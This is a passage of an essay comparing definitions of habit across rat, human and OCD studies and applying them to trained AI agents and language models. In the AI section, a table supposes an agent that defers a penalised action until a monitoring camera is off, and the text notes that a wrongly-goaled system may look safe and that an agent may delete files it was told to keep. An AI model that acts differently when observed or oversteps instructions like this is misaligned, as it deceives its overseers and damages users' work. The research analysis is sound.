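U = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 4

The score ranges from 0, for a rat that performs only one of the four sequences, to 1, for a rat that performs all four equally often. A rat that performs the correct sequence on 70% of trials and each of the others on 10% scores about 0.68. If it performs the correct sequence on 85% of trials and each of the others on 5%, its score falls to about 0.42.

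By the end of training, the rats given 60 sessions had lower scores than the rats given 20, performed more correct sequences per minute, and varied less in how long they took to start. They moved from one lever to the other no faster, so the extra training increased only some signs of automaticity.

Garr and Delamater then let each rat eat freely for an hour, either the pellets it had been earning or a different kind, and gave it a five-minute extinction test. Both groups performed fewer correct sequences after filling up on the pellets they had been earning than after filling up on the other kind. The effect was perhaps smaller after 60 sessions (F = 2.62, compared with 4.60 after 20) but still significant. More practice had made the rats' behaviour more automatic without making it insensitive to the outcome.

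The timing of the movements was more complicated.

| Time measured in a correct sequence | Effect of devaluation after 20 sessions | Effect of devaluation after 60 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| From the levers appearing to the left press | Slower | No reliable effect |
| From the left press to the right press | No reliable effect | Slower |
| From the right press to the food tray | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

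In Dezfouli and Balleine's theory, a rat decides whether to start a chunk of actions and then runs through it whatever the food is worth. The rats with 20 training sessions fit this description, but the rats with 60, which should fit it better, hesitated partway through the sequence. Garr and Delamater suggest that goal-directed control moves from the start of a sequence to its completion as training continues. They may be right, but they tested the effect in each group separately and did not test whether it differed between the groups.

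Other rats do lose sensitivity to the outcome as their behaviour becomes automatic. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats pressed a lever five times whenever it slid into the chamber. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but rapidly became insensitive with more training. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* describes pressing learned this way as automated and relatively insensitive to devaluation.

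It isn't clear why the results differ. A noticeable signal can't be the whole explanation, because Garr and Delamater's levers also slid into the chamber on every trial. Strict training can't fully explain the difference either. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats trained to poke their noses into a series of holes became insensitive when every error brought a time-out, but Garr and Delamater punished errors with a wait too. Their rats, however, had to choose between two levers, which may have kept them attentive to the reward each sequence produced.

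### A month of practice on a phone

Banca and colleagues wanted to measure habits in people without relying on the devaluation test. For *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024), they had 32 people with OCD and 33 healthy volunteers practise at home for at least 30 days on a phone app that worked rather like a small piano. Participants learned two sequences of six moves, with some moves using one finger and others two or three together, and had to complete each sequence correctly at least 40 times a day.

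The researchers measured automaticity by how closely the rhythm of each performance matched the one before. Six moves have five intervals between them, and the score C is the sum of the changes in those intervals, ignoring whether each became longer or shorter. If someone's intervals were 250, 300, 280, 200 and 320 milliseconds, and next time they were 240, 310, 270, 230 and 300, then

C = 10 + 10 + 10 + 30 + 20 = 80 milliseconds.

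In both groups, C fell with practice and levelled off at around 300 milliseconds, or about 60 milliseconds per interval. Patients took longer than volunteers to become automatic, although Banca and colleagues had predicted the opposite. On the sequence that earned points every time, the typical patient needed 198 trials to close about 63% of the gap between C's starting and final levels, and the typical volunteer needed 142.

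However, the patients reported more automatic behaviour in daily life than the volunteers did. On the automaticity part of the Creature of Habit Scale questionnaire, the patients averaged 32.9 and the volunteers 26.3, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The questionnaire results therefore suggest that people with OCD form habits more readily than other people, while the app results suggest that they don't. Some of this disagreement may arise because the two measures cover different behaviours.

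After the month of practice, participants came to the laboratory and chose between treasure chests, each of which they opened with a particular sequence of moves. In three conditions, the familiar sequence earned less money than the alternative, and both groups mostly chose the alternative. In another condition, the chests paid equally well, but participants could open one of them with any three moves. The patients chose the longer, familiar sequence more often than the volunteers did in this condition (p = 0.04). This result is fragile, because the two groups made similar choices in a comparable test without money.

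### Did the app create habits?

In the reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper, one reviewer said that the task had not allowed the researchers to test whether the sequences were resistant to devaluation. Another thought the researchers had tested this and found that the sequences were not resistant. Participants gave up the familiar sequence when something else brought a better reward, so this reviewer saw evidence of skill but not of habit.

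Banca and colleagues replied that the sequences met the rest of Balleine and Dezfouli's criteria, since participants performed them quickly, with little variation and as chunks. They also cited Kruglanski and Szumowska, who object that defining habits as independent of goals rules out in advance the possibility that goals drive them. And they argued that what makes someone begin a sequence has no bearing on whether stimulus-response (S-R) associations control it once it has begun.

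That last argument is the best. A person who picks the better-paid chest has evaluated the sequence as a whole, but we don't know whether she would evaluate each move while performing it. The test also took place in a new setting, with playdough keys instead of a phone screen, and Bouton found that a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control in rats. The reviewer was right, though, that participants' choices of sequence were sensitive to money, and nobody had devalued a single move within a sequence.

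Banca and colleagues also pointed to the patients who chose the familiar sequence when an easier one brought the same reward. But they suggest these patients had come to value the sequence for itself. Patients had practised more than the volunteers, and those whose symptoms improved most over the month were more likely to prefer the familiar sequence to the three-move one (r = 0.35). If patients enjoyed the sequence or found it soothing, they were choosing it for a goal, as Banca and colleagues acknowledge in their reply.

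The reviewer quoted Watson and colleagues' suggestion that researchers distinguish "devaluation-insensitive habits" from "procedural habits", while Banca and colleagues quoted a passage from the same review encouraging researchers to develop tasks that measure other features of habits. Banca and colleagues eventually adopted the term "procedural habits" but said that the disagreement was semantic and didn't alter their findings. The choice of definition doesn't change what participants did, but it affects how the findings bear on earlier research. An earlier team reported that people with OCD kept responding to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them. That team was measuring something different from progress on the app, so the patients' slower progress there doesn't contradict the earlier result.

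### Do people who score high on one mark score high on the others?

Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control in experimental and real-life settings*, compared a devaluation test with a habit that people formed at their own front doors. Each of 38 participants put a coloured cover on their door key and a different one on a dummy key. After three or six weeks, they swapped the covers. They kept a diary of how much time, effort and attention it took to find the right key, and whether they reached for the wrong one. They also played a version of the fruit game in the laboratory.

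After the swap, people reported spending more time and effort and making more mistakes, as expected if the old colour had become a cue. But the size of this increase was not significantly related to how well they withheld responses for devalued fruit (ρ = 0.12). People who did worse on the devaluation test reported a larger increase in attention to their keys (ρ = −0.39). Linnebank and colleagues suggest that people with weaker goal-directed control have to concentrate harder to change what they do, but the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

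With only 38 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. Unreliable measures also make related things look unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two marks of habit had a true correlation of 0.5, and their measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, we would expect an observed correlation of only about 0.32. So Linnebank and colleagues' result is weak evidence that automaticity and insensitivity are unrelated.

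However, noise of this kind would not turn a positive relationship into the negative one that Gera and colleagues report in their preprint. People whose movements were faster and more regular were less likely to keep responding after devaluation. The researchers found this in an initial study, a preregistered second study, and three independent datasets, with 1,065 people in total.

In an online summary, Gera (2025) adds that the initial study had 193 participants and that longer training made people more habitual. As with the typists, practice may therefore make people both more fluent and more habitual, even if the more fluent people are less habitual than others, possibly because attentive people learn the movements well and also take more notice when the experimenter devalues an outcome. If so, fluent movement doesn't protect anyone from forming habits, but researchers still can't use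 it to identify people whose behaviour is insensitive to its outcome.

Self-reported habit may not be a single thing either. In *Differential influence of habit components on compulsive and problematic reward-seeking behavior*, Wuensch, Stussi and colleagues (2025) gave the Creature of Habit Scale to samples of 381 and 285 people, mostly psychology students. Sixteen of its statements concern a liking for routine, such as always doing things in the same order or place. The other 11 concern automatic responses, such as finishing a packet of biscuits because it is there. Routine was associated with compulsivity, and automaticity with problematic media use.

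Wuensch and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that people who kept responding during contingency degradation tended to score higher on automaticity but not on routine. This suggests that self-reports and laboratory tests overlap somewhat, provided that researchers score the two parts of the scale separately. Wuensch and colleagues didn't test devaluation or contingency degradation themselves, so their results only relate questionnaires to other questionnaires. The division between routine and automaticity may also be less clear in patients, since Banca and colleagues' patients scored higher than the volunteers on both routine (by about 0.7 standard deviations) and automaticity.

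### Five cases

The table applies the four definitions to five cases, using the modest version of the cue definition, which leaves out S-R links.

| Case | Insensitive to its outcome? | Triggered by a cue? | Automatic through repetition? | Run off as one unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lever press by one of Adams's overtrained rats | Yes | Probably | Probably | Perhaps, together with the walk to the tray |
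| A skilled typist writing a new letter | No | No | Yes in how she types, no in how she starts | Yes, within familiar words |
| Brushing one's teeth every evening | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Perhaps, as part of a bedtime routine |
| A confused novice pressing a lever | Yes | No | No | No |
| A practised sequence that someone performs to earn money | No | No | Yes in how she performs it, no in how she starts | Yes |

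The overtrained lever press comes closest to satisfying every definition, but mainly because researchers assume it has the features they haven't measured. Adams didn't test which cue his rats were responding to or how regular their movements were. Some evidence counts against treating the press and the visit to the tray as one unit. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation*, mice with extended training kept pressing after devaluation but still adjusted how often they licked and checked for the reward. If pressing and checking had become one unit, they should have changed together, unless the mice dropped only the checks that didn't follow a press.

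The typist writes because she wants to send the letter, and she would stop if she heard that the matter had been settled. But if someone offered her money to avoid the letter "e", she would probably keep typing it for a while. So her writing is goal-directed, while many of her keystrokes may be insensitive to their outcomes. The person performing a practised sequence for money is similar, except that she makes the same moves every time. In both cases, researchers could resolve most of the disagreement by saying which part of the behaviour they were classifying.

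Evidence on toothbrushing is lacking because researchers can't ethically run a devaluation test on it. Some people who pick up the toothbrush without thinking would probably stop if they learned that brushing was useless, while others might still start brushing. Both groups would give the same answers on an automaticity questionnaire, but only the second would have a habit if habits are defined by insensitivity to their outcomes.

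The definitions conflict most clearly over novices. If insensitivity is enough to make a behaviour a habit, Iguchi's rats had a habit after only two days of training. A defender of this definition could add that the behaviour must once have been sensitive to its outcome. That would exclude novices, but it would also exclude any response that became habitual without first being goal-directed. Researchers would also have to test every animal or group at least twice.

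### One mark, a cluster or separate words

One response is to define habits by a single feature and treat the others as optional. If that feature is insensitivity to outcomes, decades of research on rats can continue unchanged, but much of the research on patients and everyday life did not measure habits.

For example, Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026), in *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, asked 313 people who snacked out of habit to report for 13 weeks on how automatic their snacking felt. People who tried to replace the snack, resist it or keep it out of reach reported a faster drop in automaticity in the first week than people who tried none of these. Edgren and colleagues measured automaticity, though they note that laboratory researchers consider outcome insensitivity a defining feature of habits. If it is essential,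 we know that snacking came to feel less automatic but not whether any habit weakened.

Defining habits by automaticity instead would suit research on snacking, where people can report it in questionnaires. With rats, researchers would have to rely on the speed or regularity of movement, and by those measures the typist has a habit of writing letters. They would also have to reconsider every experiment in which they classed rats' behaviour as habitual because devaluing the outcome didn't change it.

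Another response is to define habit by a cluster of features that usually occur together, much as doctors diagnose some illnesses when a patient has enough of the symptoms. Watson and colleagues observe that most definitions already describe habits as quick, automatic and triggered by stimuli or contexts. A cluster definition allows for unusual cases, and Banca and colleagues came close to using one when they argued that their sequences met enough of Balleine and Dezfouli's criteria.

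It is hard to decide how many features are enough. If any two of the four will do, one team could study behaviour that is insensitive to its outcome and triggered by a cue, while another studied behaviour that is automatic and chunked. Both teams would call the behaviour a habit, although the two behaviours might share none of the four features. Requiring three of the four guarantees that any two habits share at least two features, but most studies measure only one or two, which wouldn't be enough to show that a behaviour is a habit.

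A cluster is also worth naming only if its features tend to occur together. If each of the four marks were present in half of all practised behaviours, independently of the others, one behaviour in 16 would have all four by chance. To justify a cluster definition, researchers would need to show that the full set is much more common than it would be by chance. Garr and Delamater's rats and Gera's participants give some reason to doubt that automaticity and insensitivity are connected closely enough, though the rats that pressed a lever five times showed both. Du and colleagues also point out that skills share several features with habits, such as being acquired, so a loose cluster might include skills as well.

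The remaining option is to use separate words, as geometers do for rhombuses and rectangles. Banca and colleagues use the term "procedural habits", for example, and Edgren and colleagues could say that they studied self-reported automaticity. Separate words would make apparent contradictions easier to understand. "People with OCD report more automatic behaviour but acquire automatic finger movements more slowly" is clearer than "people with OCD have stronger habits but form them less readily".

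The drawback is that researchers could no longer assume that a finding about one kind of habit applies to another. If a drug made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, that alone would not be a reason to expect it to help people who snack without thinking. Researchers would first have to show that the two problems were related. They could give people like Edgren's participants a devaluation test with their usual snack before and after the 13 weeks, and see whether those whose snacking came to feel less automatic also became more sensitive to the snack's value to them.

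## What would each definition say of a trained AI policy?

The devaluation test suits animals, which keep learning, but many AI agents stop learning when their training ends. Such an agent then acts from a trained policy, a mapping from inputs to actions whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. In other respects, an AI agent should be easier to classify than a rat, because researchers can copy it exactly, test it thousands of times and record everything that happens inside it.

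Suppose engineers train an agent to move around a set of rooms. Each room contains a red gem and a blue gem, and the agent has time to reach only one. Red gems earn 10 points and blue gems earn 1, so the agent learns to take the red one. The engineers then freeze the weights and change the scoring so that red gems earn nothing. Whether the agent switches to blue depends partly on what its input contains.

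### An agent that never sees the prices

If the agent's input is only a picture of the room, the probability of each action a depends on the picture x and the weights θ:

π(a | x, θ)

The new scoring changes neither x nor θ, so the agent will take red gems exactly as often as before, whether it works out its route by predicting where each step will lead or uses a table that pairs each picture with a move. Since insensitivity is guaranteed in both cases, we can't learn how the agent chooses by testing for it.

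Adams and Dickinson's rats had become ill after eating the food, so they'd had a chance to learn that it was bad. The gem agent is more like a rat that hasn't eaten any pellets since someone spoiled them.

An agent with a memory could learn that red gems no longer raise its score if its input included the score. But if it learns this by taking a red gem and seeing that the score hasn't changed, it is learning from the results of its action, as rats do in a rewarded test. To imitate the extinction test, the engineers could put the agent in an empty room, hand it a red gem and let it see that the score stays the same. They would then return it to the ordinary rooms with the score hidden.

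### Prices that stayed the same throughout training

Now suppose every gem has a price tag, and during training the tags are always 10 for red gems and 1 for blue. The engineers freeze the agent's weights, change the red tags to 0 and watch what the agent does.

The rules "take the red gem" and "take the gem with the higher price" earned the same points in training, so the rewards didn't favour either rule. If the agent continues to take red gems, it may never have learned that the tags matter. If it switches to blue, it has probably learned something like the price rule. In both cases, the test measures how the policy generalises to a situation that training didn't cover. The agent might also behave erratically because it has never seen a 0 on a tag. The engineers can check for this by giving an identical copy an equally unfamiliar pair of prices in which red still has the higher price,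 such as 8 and 3.

AI safety researchers have studied failures of this kind since 2022 under the name goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

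If an experimenter had made the coin worthless, these agents would probably have behaved as before. But they might have been pursuing the end of the level, just as players of the fruit game may have been pursuing points rather than fruit.

### Prices that varied during training

Suppose instead that the engineers change the price tags in every room during training, choosing a whole number from 0 to 10 for each colour. The agent learns to take the more valuable gem. When red drops to 0, it takes the blue one, so it passes the devaluation test.

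A large enough table would pass too. There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of prices, so for 100 rooms the table needs 12,100 entries, each giving the move for one room and one pair of prices. No entry records that moving left leads to a gem. Each is a stimulus-response (S-R) link in which the prices are part of the stimulus.

To rule out a lookup table, the engineers can test the agent with gem values it has never seen. For example, an agent in a larger building with three routes might be trained only on cases where a single colour of gem has value. It learns to go left when only red gems have value and right when only blue gems do.

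| Route | Red gems | Blue gems | Points if only red counts | Points if only blue counts | Points if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When both colours count for the first time, the table has no entry. An agent that works out what every route would earn should take the middle one, while an agent that can only choose between routes it has already learned should go right. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which people saw before each trial how much each kind of reward would count. On a final trial with new weightings, they tended to choose whichever old strategy now worked better, even when another strategy would have earned more.

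An agent can also adapt when rewards change without planning step by step. Carvalho and colleagues explain how it could do this with a successor representation, a stored prediction of where its usual behaviour will take it. Suppose it has learned that the left door leads to a red gem 90% of the time and a blue one 10%, while the right door leads to red 20% of the time and blue 80%. If red gems are worth 10 points and blue gems 1, the left door is worth 9.1 points and the right door 2.8. If red gems drop to 0, the left door is worth 0.1 and the right door 0.8, so the agent immediately switches to the right door.

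Suppose the engineers restore the old prices but rearrange the corridors so that the left door usually leads to blue. They let the agent explore the corridors without going through either door. Its stored predictions about the doors don't change, so it still goes left. A planner would combine what it knows about the doors with what it has just learned about the corridors. In an experiment by Momennejad and others, people adapted to both kinds of change, but did better when only the rewards had changed. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the earlier devaluation results could have come from either stored predictions or planning.

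The agent with stored predictions seems to be goal-directed under Heyes and Dickinson's conditions, since it uses what its action leads to and what that outcome is now worth. But it has no model of individual steps to plan with, so model-based control is too narrow a definition of goal-directed action.

In a fair devaluation test, the policy must receive information, through its input or memory, that an outcome has lost its value, and the experimenters need to show separately that the policy can use such information. They should choose outcome values and rooms that didn't appear together in training, hide the score, and compare the agent with a copy that faces an equally unfamiliar but harmless change. They should also change what the actions lead to, because an agent can adapt to new outcome values without adapting to new corridors.

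Getting enough trials is easier than it is with rats. If each copy goes through 10,000 rooms, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in how often they take red extends at most about 1.2 percentage points either side of the measured difference. But the result describes only that one agent, just as 10,000 trials with one rat would describe only that rat. To find out what a training method usually produces, engineers have to train several agents from different starting weights.

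### A devaluation experiment for a language-model agent

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent to find out whether compulsive behaviour could come from weak goal-directed control or from excessive habit. Researchers would reward the agent for particular responses to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. The agent would receive no feedback during the test.

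If long training creates a habit, only the extensively trained copy should keep responding when the outcome is worthless. It should still represent which response earns which outcome, and researchers should be able to restore its sensitivity to the outcome by silencing the pathway from cue to response. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding and represent less about the outcomes, and silencing the pathway shouldn't restore sensitivity.

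In the separate phase, the agent should encounter the worthless outcome without making the response that used to earn it, as the rats did in the empty cage.

Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text that describes habits, so it might keep responding because stories about long practice usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore test another copy of the model that reads a written account of the training but doesn't undergo it. They would also ask models from other companies to predict the results. They give most weight to the effect of silencing the pathway, because the agent reads the same text before and after. However, this requires researchers to be able to distinguish the network's habitual parts from its goal-directed ones.

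All this is a proposal, and Schulz and Scheuber report no results for it. They audited 43 published studies, most of which apply psychiatric terms to machines, and checked whether other models could predict the results of one of them. Three of the 43 tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, none conclusively. One of those three was their own earlier preprint, whose experiment resembles contingency degradation more than devaluation. It used 16 pairs of copies of a small language model. The two copies in each pair made the same responses and got the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its responses. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster.

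*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether new information affects an agent's actions at all. It reports that agents' final actions followed the information that should have decided them, and went wrong when that information was missing or scrambled. This check is useful before a devaluation test, but the table of rooms and prices would pass it.

### Is every policy a habit?

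If a habit is a response triggered by a cue, almost everything a trained policy does is a habit. The policy produces every action in response to an input, usually after much repetition in training. Under this definition, even a chess program that plans many moves ahead would be acting from habit.

The modest version of the definition avoids this by requiring that the cue trigger the action without any expectation of the outcome. But engineers then have to find out whether the network predicts outcomes, and they can't infer that from the training method. "Model-free" describes how training changed the weights, by making actions that led to more reward more likely, and not the computation that the finished network performs. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used model-free methods to train a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from step to step, on many related tasks. With its weights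 fixed, the network could still learn from rewards through changes in its activity, and in a two-stage gambling task it chose much as a planner would.

Choices alone can't show whether such a network is planning, because a lookup table with rich enough inputs could make the same choices. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

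They could read the network's plan from its activity, including which squares the agent would step on and which way it would push each box. To test whether this plan controlled the agent, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and the first step of the long route as one it would take. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% when they made random changes of similar size. When the routes involved pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

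Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network with the same design in more detail. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a route meets an obstacle, a signal travels back along the route and cancels it. Removing what the network had stored in the 59 channels that hold its plans cut the number of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels they tested.

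This is good evidence that model-free training can produce a planner, but it comes mainly from one puzzle and one kind of network. Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

The Sokoban agent is an awkward case for defining habits by outcome insensitivity. Its input shows walls, boxes and targets, but not what a box on a target is worth. If engineers fixed its weights and then began deducting points for every box on a target, it would still plan how to put boxes there. All its pushing is therefore habitual by that definition, because the agent is insensitive to the value of its outcome. The modest cue definition wouldn't count the pushing as habitual, since the agent's predictions influence what it does. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. So it can adjust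 to changes in what its actions achieve, but not to changes in what the result is worth.

Engineers can also build cue-triggered responses into an agent deliberately. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, did this to make simulated people more believable. One part of their agent retrieves an action when the situation resembles a stored cue, another predicts what actions would lead to, and an arbiter gives each action a score:

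drive = w × value for the current goal + (1 − w) × habit strength

Suppose a habitual action has a habit strength of 0.8 and a value of 0.2, while an alternative has a habit strength of 0 and a value of 0.6. If w is 0.7, the habitual action scores 0.38 and the alternative 0.42. If stress lowers w to 0.35, the habitual action scores higher, at 0.59 to the alternative's 0.21.

Bao and colleagues put this agent's habits in a separate part, so researchers could silence them just as Schulz and Scheuber propose. But Bao and colleagues compiled 571 habits from research on people and had a language model choose some for each character, so the agent didn't acquire them by practice. Under a definition that requires repetition, they are imitations of habits.

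### Answering directly or reasoning first

Speed is a poor test of whether a network's output is automatic, because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whether or not training has covered the subject thoroughly. The "outside awareness" criterion is even harder to apply. A more useful version of the automaticity definition might contrast an answer a model gives immediately with one it gives after writing out its reasoning.

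Engineers could then run something like Hardwick's experiment by telling a language-model agent that red gems are worthless and asking it to move, sometimes straight away and sometimes after reasoning. If it took red when moving straight away but blue after reasoning, its response to red gems would resemble the old key presses that people made under time pressure.

The contrast is rough, because a network can plan without writing anything. The Sokoban agent produces no text, yet its plans improved when Bush and colleagues made it wait before moving. Language models may also do some planning without writing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate a grid one move at a time. They trained a small decoder to predict the model's moves from its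 internal activity. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

The decoder also predicted the first five moves before any reasoning in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model had some information about later moves before it wrote anything. This doesn't show that the information controlled the model's choices, which didn't change when Arghal and colleagues edited the activity in a single layer at the places where they had read it.

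### Agents that commit to several moves

Some robot policies choose a block of movements at once and carry it out before choosing again. Dezfouli and Balleine's theory fits these policies unusually well because engineers know exactly where each block begins and ends.

Suppose the gem agent commits to eight moves at a time, and its input shows red's value dropping to 0 after the third move. It makes five more moves towards a worthless gem and then turns around. An experimenter who counted only those five moves would call them insensitive to the outcome, but the next block of moves would show that the agent had adapted.

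But the agent moved in blocks of eight on its first day of training, because the engineers had chosen that number. If a habit has to develop through repetition, this agent's sequences don't qualify, however closely they resemble chunks in other ways.

Finding a stored sequence inside a network is not enough to show that the network executes it as a unit. Taufeeque's Sokoban network holds a whole route in its activity, but it selects a move again at every step and can drop a part of the route that leads into an obstacle.

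### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers who study language models have developed other measures of goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best can therefore score higher than a strong one that doesn't try. Their measure is

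GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower, and a model could reach 17.5 cm if it measured as well as it can, but it reaches only 17 cm. It gained 2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, so its score is 0.8. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025 and found that most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Newer models have replaced these, so the individual results are out of date.

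A high score doesn't rule out habit. While red gems are valuable, an agent that always takes red scores 1, whatever the cause. Researchers can learn more by measuring again after a devaluation. If red is now worth 0 and blue 1, an agent that chooses at random averages 0.5 and a capable one could earn 1. An agent that still always takes red earns 0, so its score is (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or −1.

Everitt and colleagues also considered persistence as a metric, counting how many times a model measured a block when that was its only task. They point out that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so this count can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

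Arghal and colleagues ran a test that looks more like a search for habits. In one version of their grid, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. In another there was no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games.

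That would make the key a cue that prompts the agent to approach whether or not the key is currently useful. But some wasted moves would head towards the key by chance, since up to two of the four directions bring an agent closer to any given square. The agent may also have had a mistaken belief about where things were, which can make an agent look habitual just as it can a rat. In the grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from the model's activity and found that, on average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

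Researchers can ask a language model what it is trying to do, though its answer has some of the weaknesses of a questionnaire. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how agents drift from their assigned goals, put this question to agents that managed investments. After a switch between goals such as raising profits and cutting emissions, some agents described a mixture of the two. This suggests that an earlier goal can affect what an agent says after its instructions change, but we can't tell from this whether that goal or a cue controls its trades.

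### Which predictions depend on the label?

Suppose engineers tell the gem agent that red gems are now worthless, and it keeps taking them. The colour red might trigger a stored response, or the agent might be planning how to get red gems because training gave it that goal. In both cases the agent is insensitive to the change in value, but we would expect the two mechanisms to produce different behaviour in other situations.

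| What the engineers do | If red triggers a stored response | If the agent plans to get red gems |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | It gets stuck or wanders | It looks for another route |
| Paint the red gems grey but label them "red" | It probably stops taking them | It may continue, if it can read the label |
| Provide an unfamiliar tool for reaching gems | It ignores the tool | It may work out how to use it |
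| Penalise taking red gems only when a camera is on | It takes them anyway, unless it learns the camera as a cue | It may wait until the camera is off |

The planning agent is the greater safety concern. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe or unethical means towards a longer-term goal. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour serves that goal, so engineers could mistake it for a safe one. A stored response can still do damage. For example, an agent that always deletes its working files when it finishes a job may delete files someone has just asked it to keep. But engineers can predict when it will do this and prevent it by removing the cue or retraining the response.

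An engineer who called both agents habitual, because neither responds to the new price, might try to stop the planner by blocking its usual route. She would make the same mistake if she assumed that model-free training can only produce stored responses. In Bush and colleagues' network, which was trained this way, an attractive route sometimes turned out to be impossible, and the agent planned a longer way round. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their Sokoban network, which had the same kind of training, as a mesa-optimizer, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. What it learned differs slightly from what its training rewarded, though the difference is harmless in a puzzle. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the values in its plans don't reflect the length of a route. It tends to take shorter routes only because they are the first to connect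 a box to a target.
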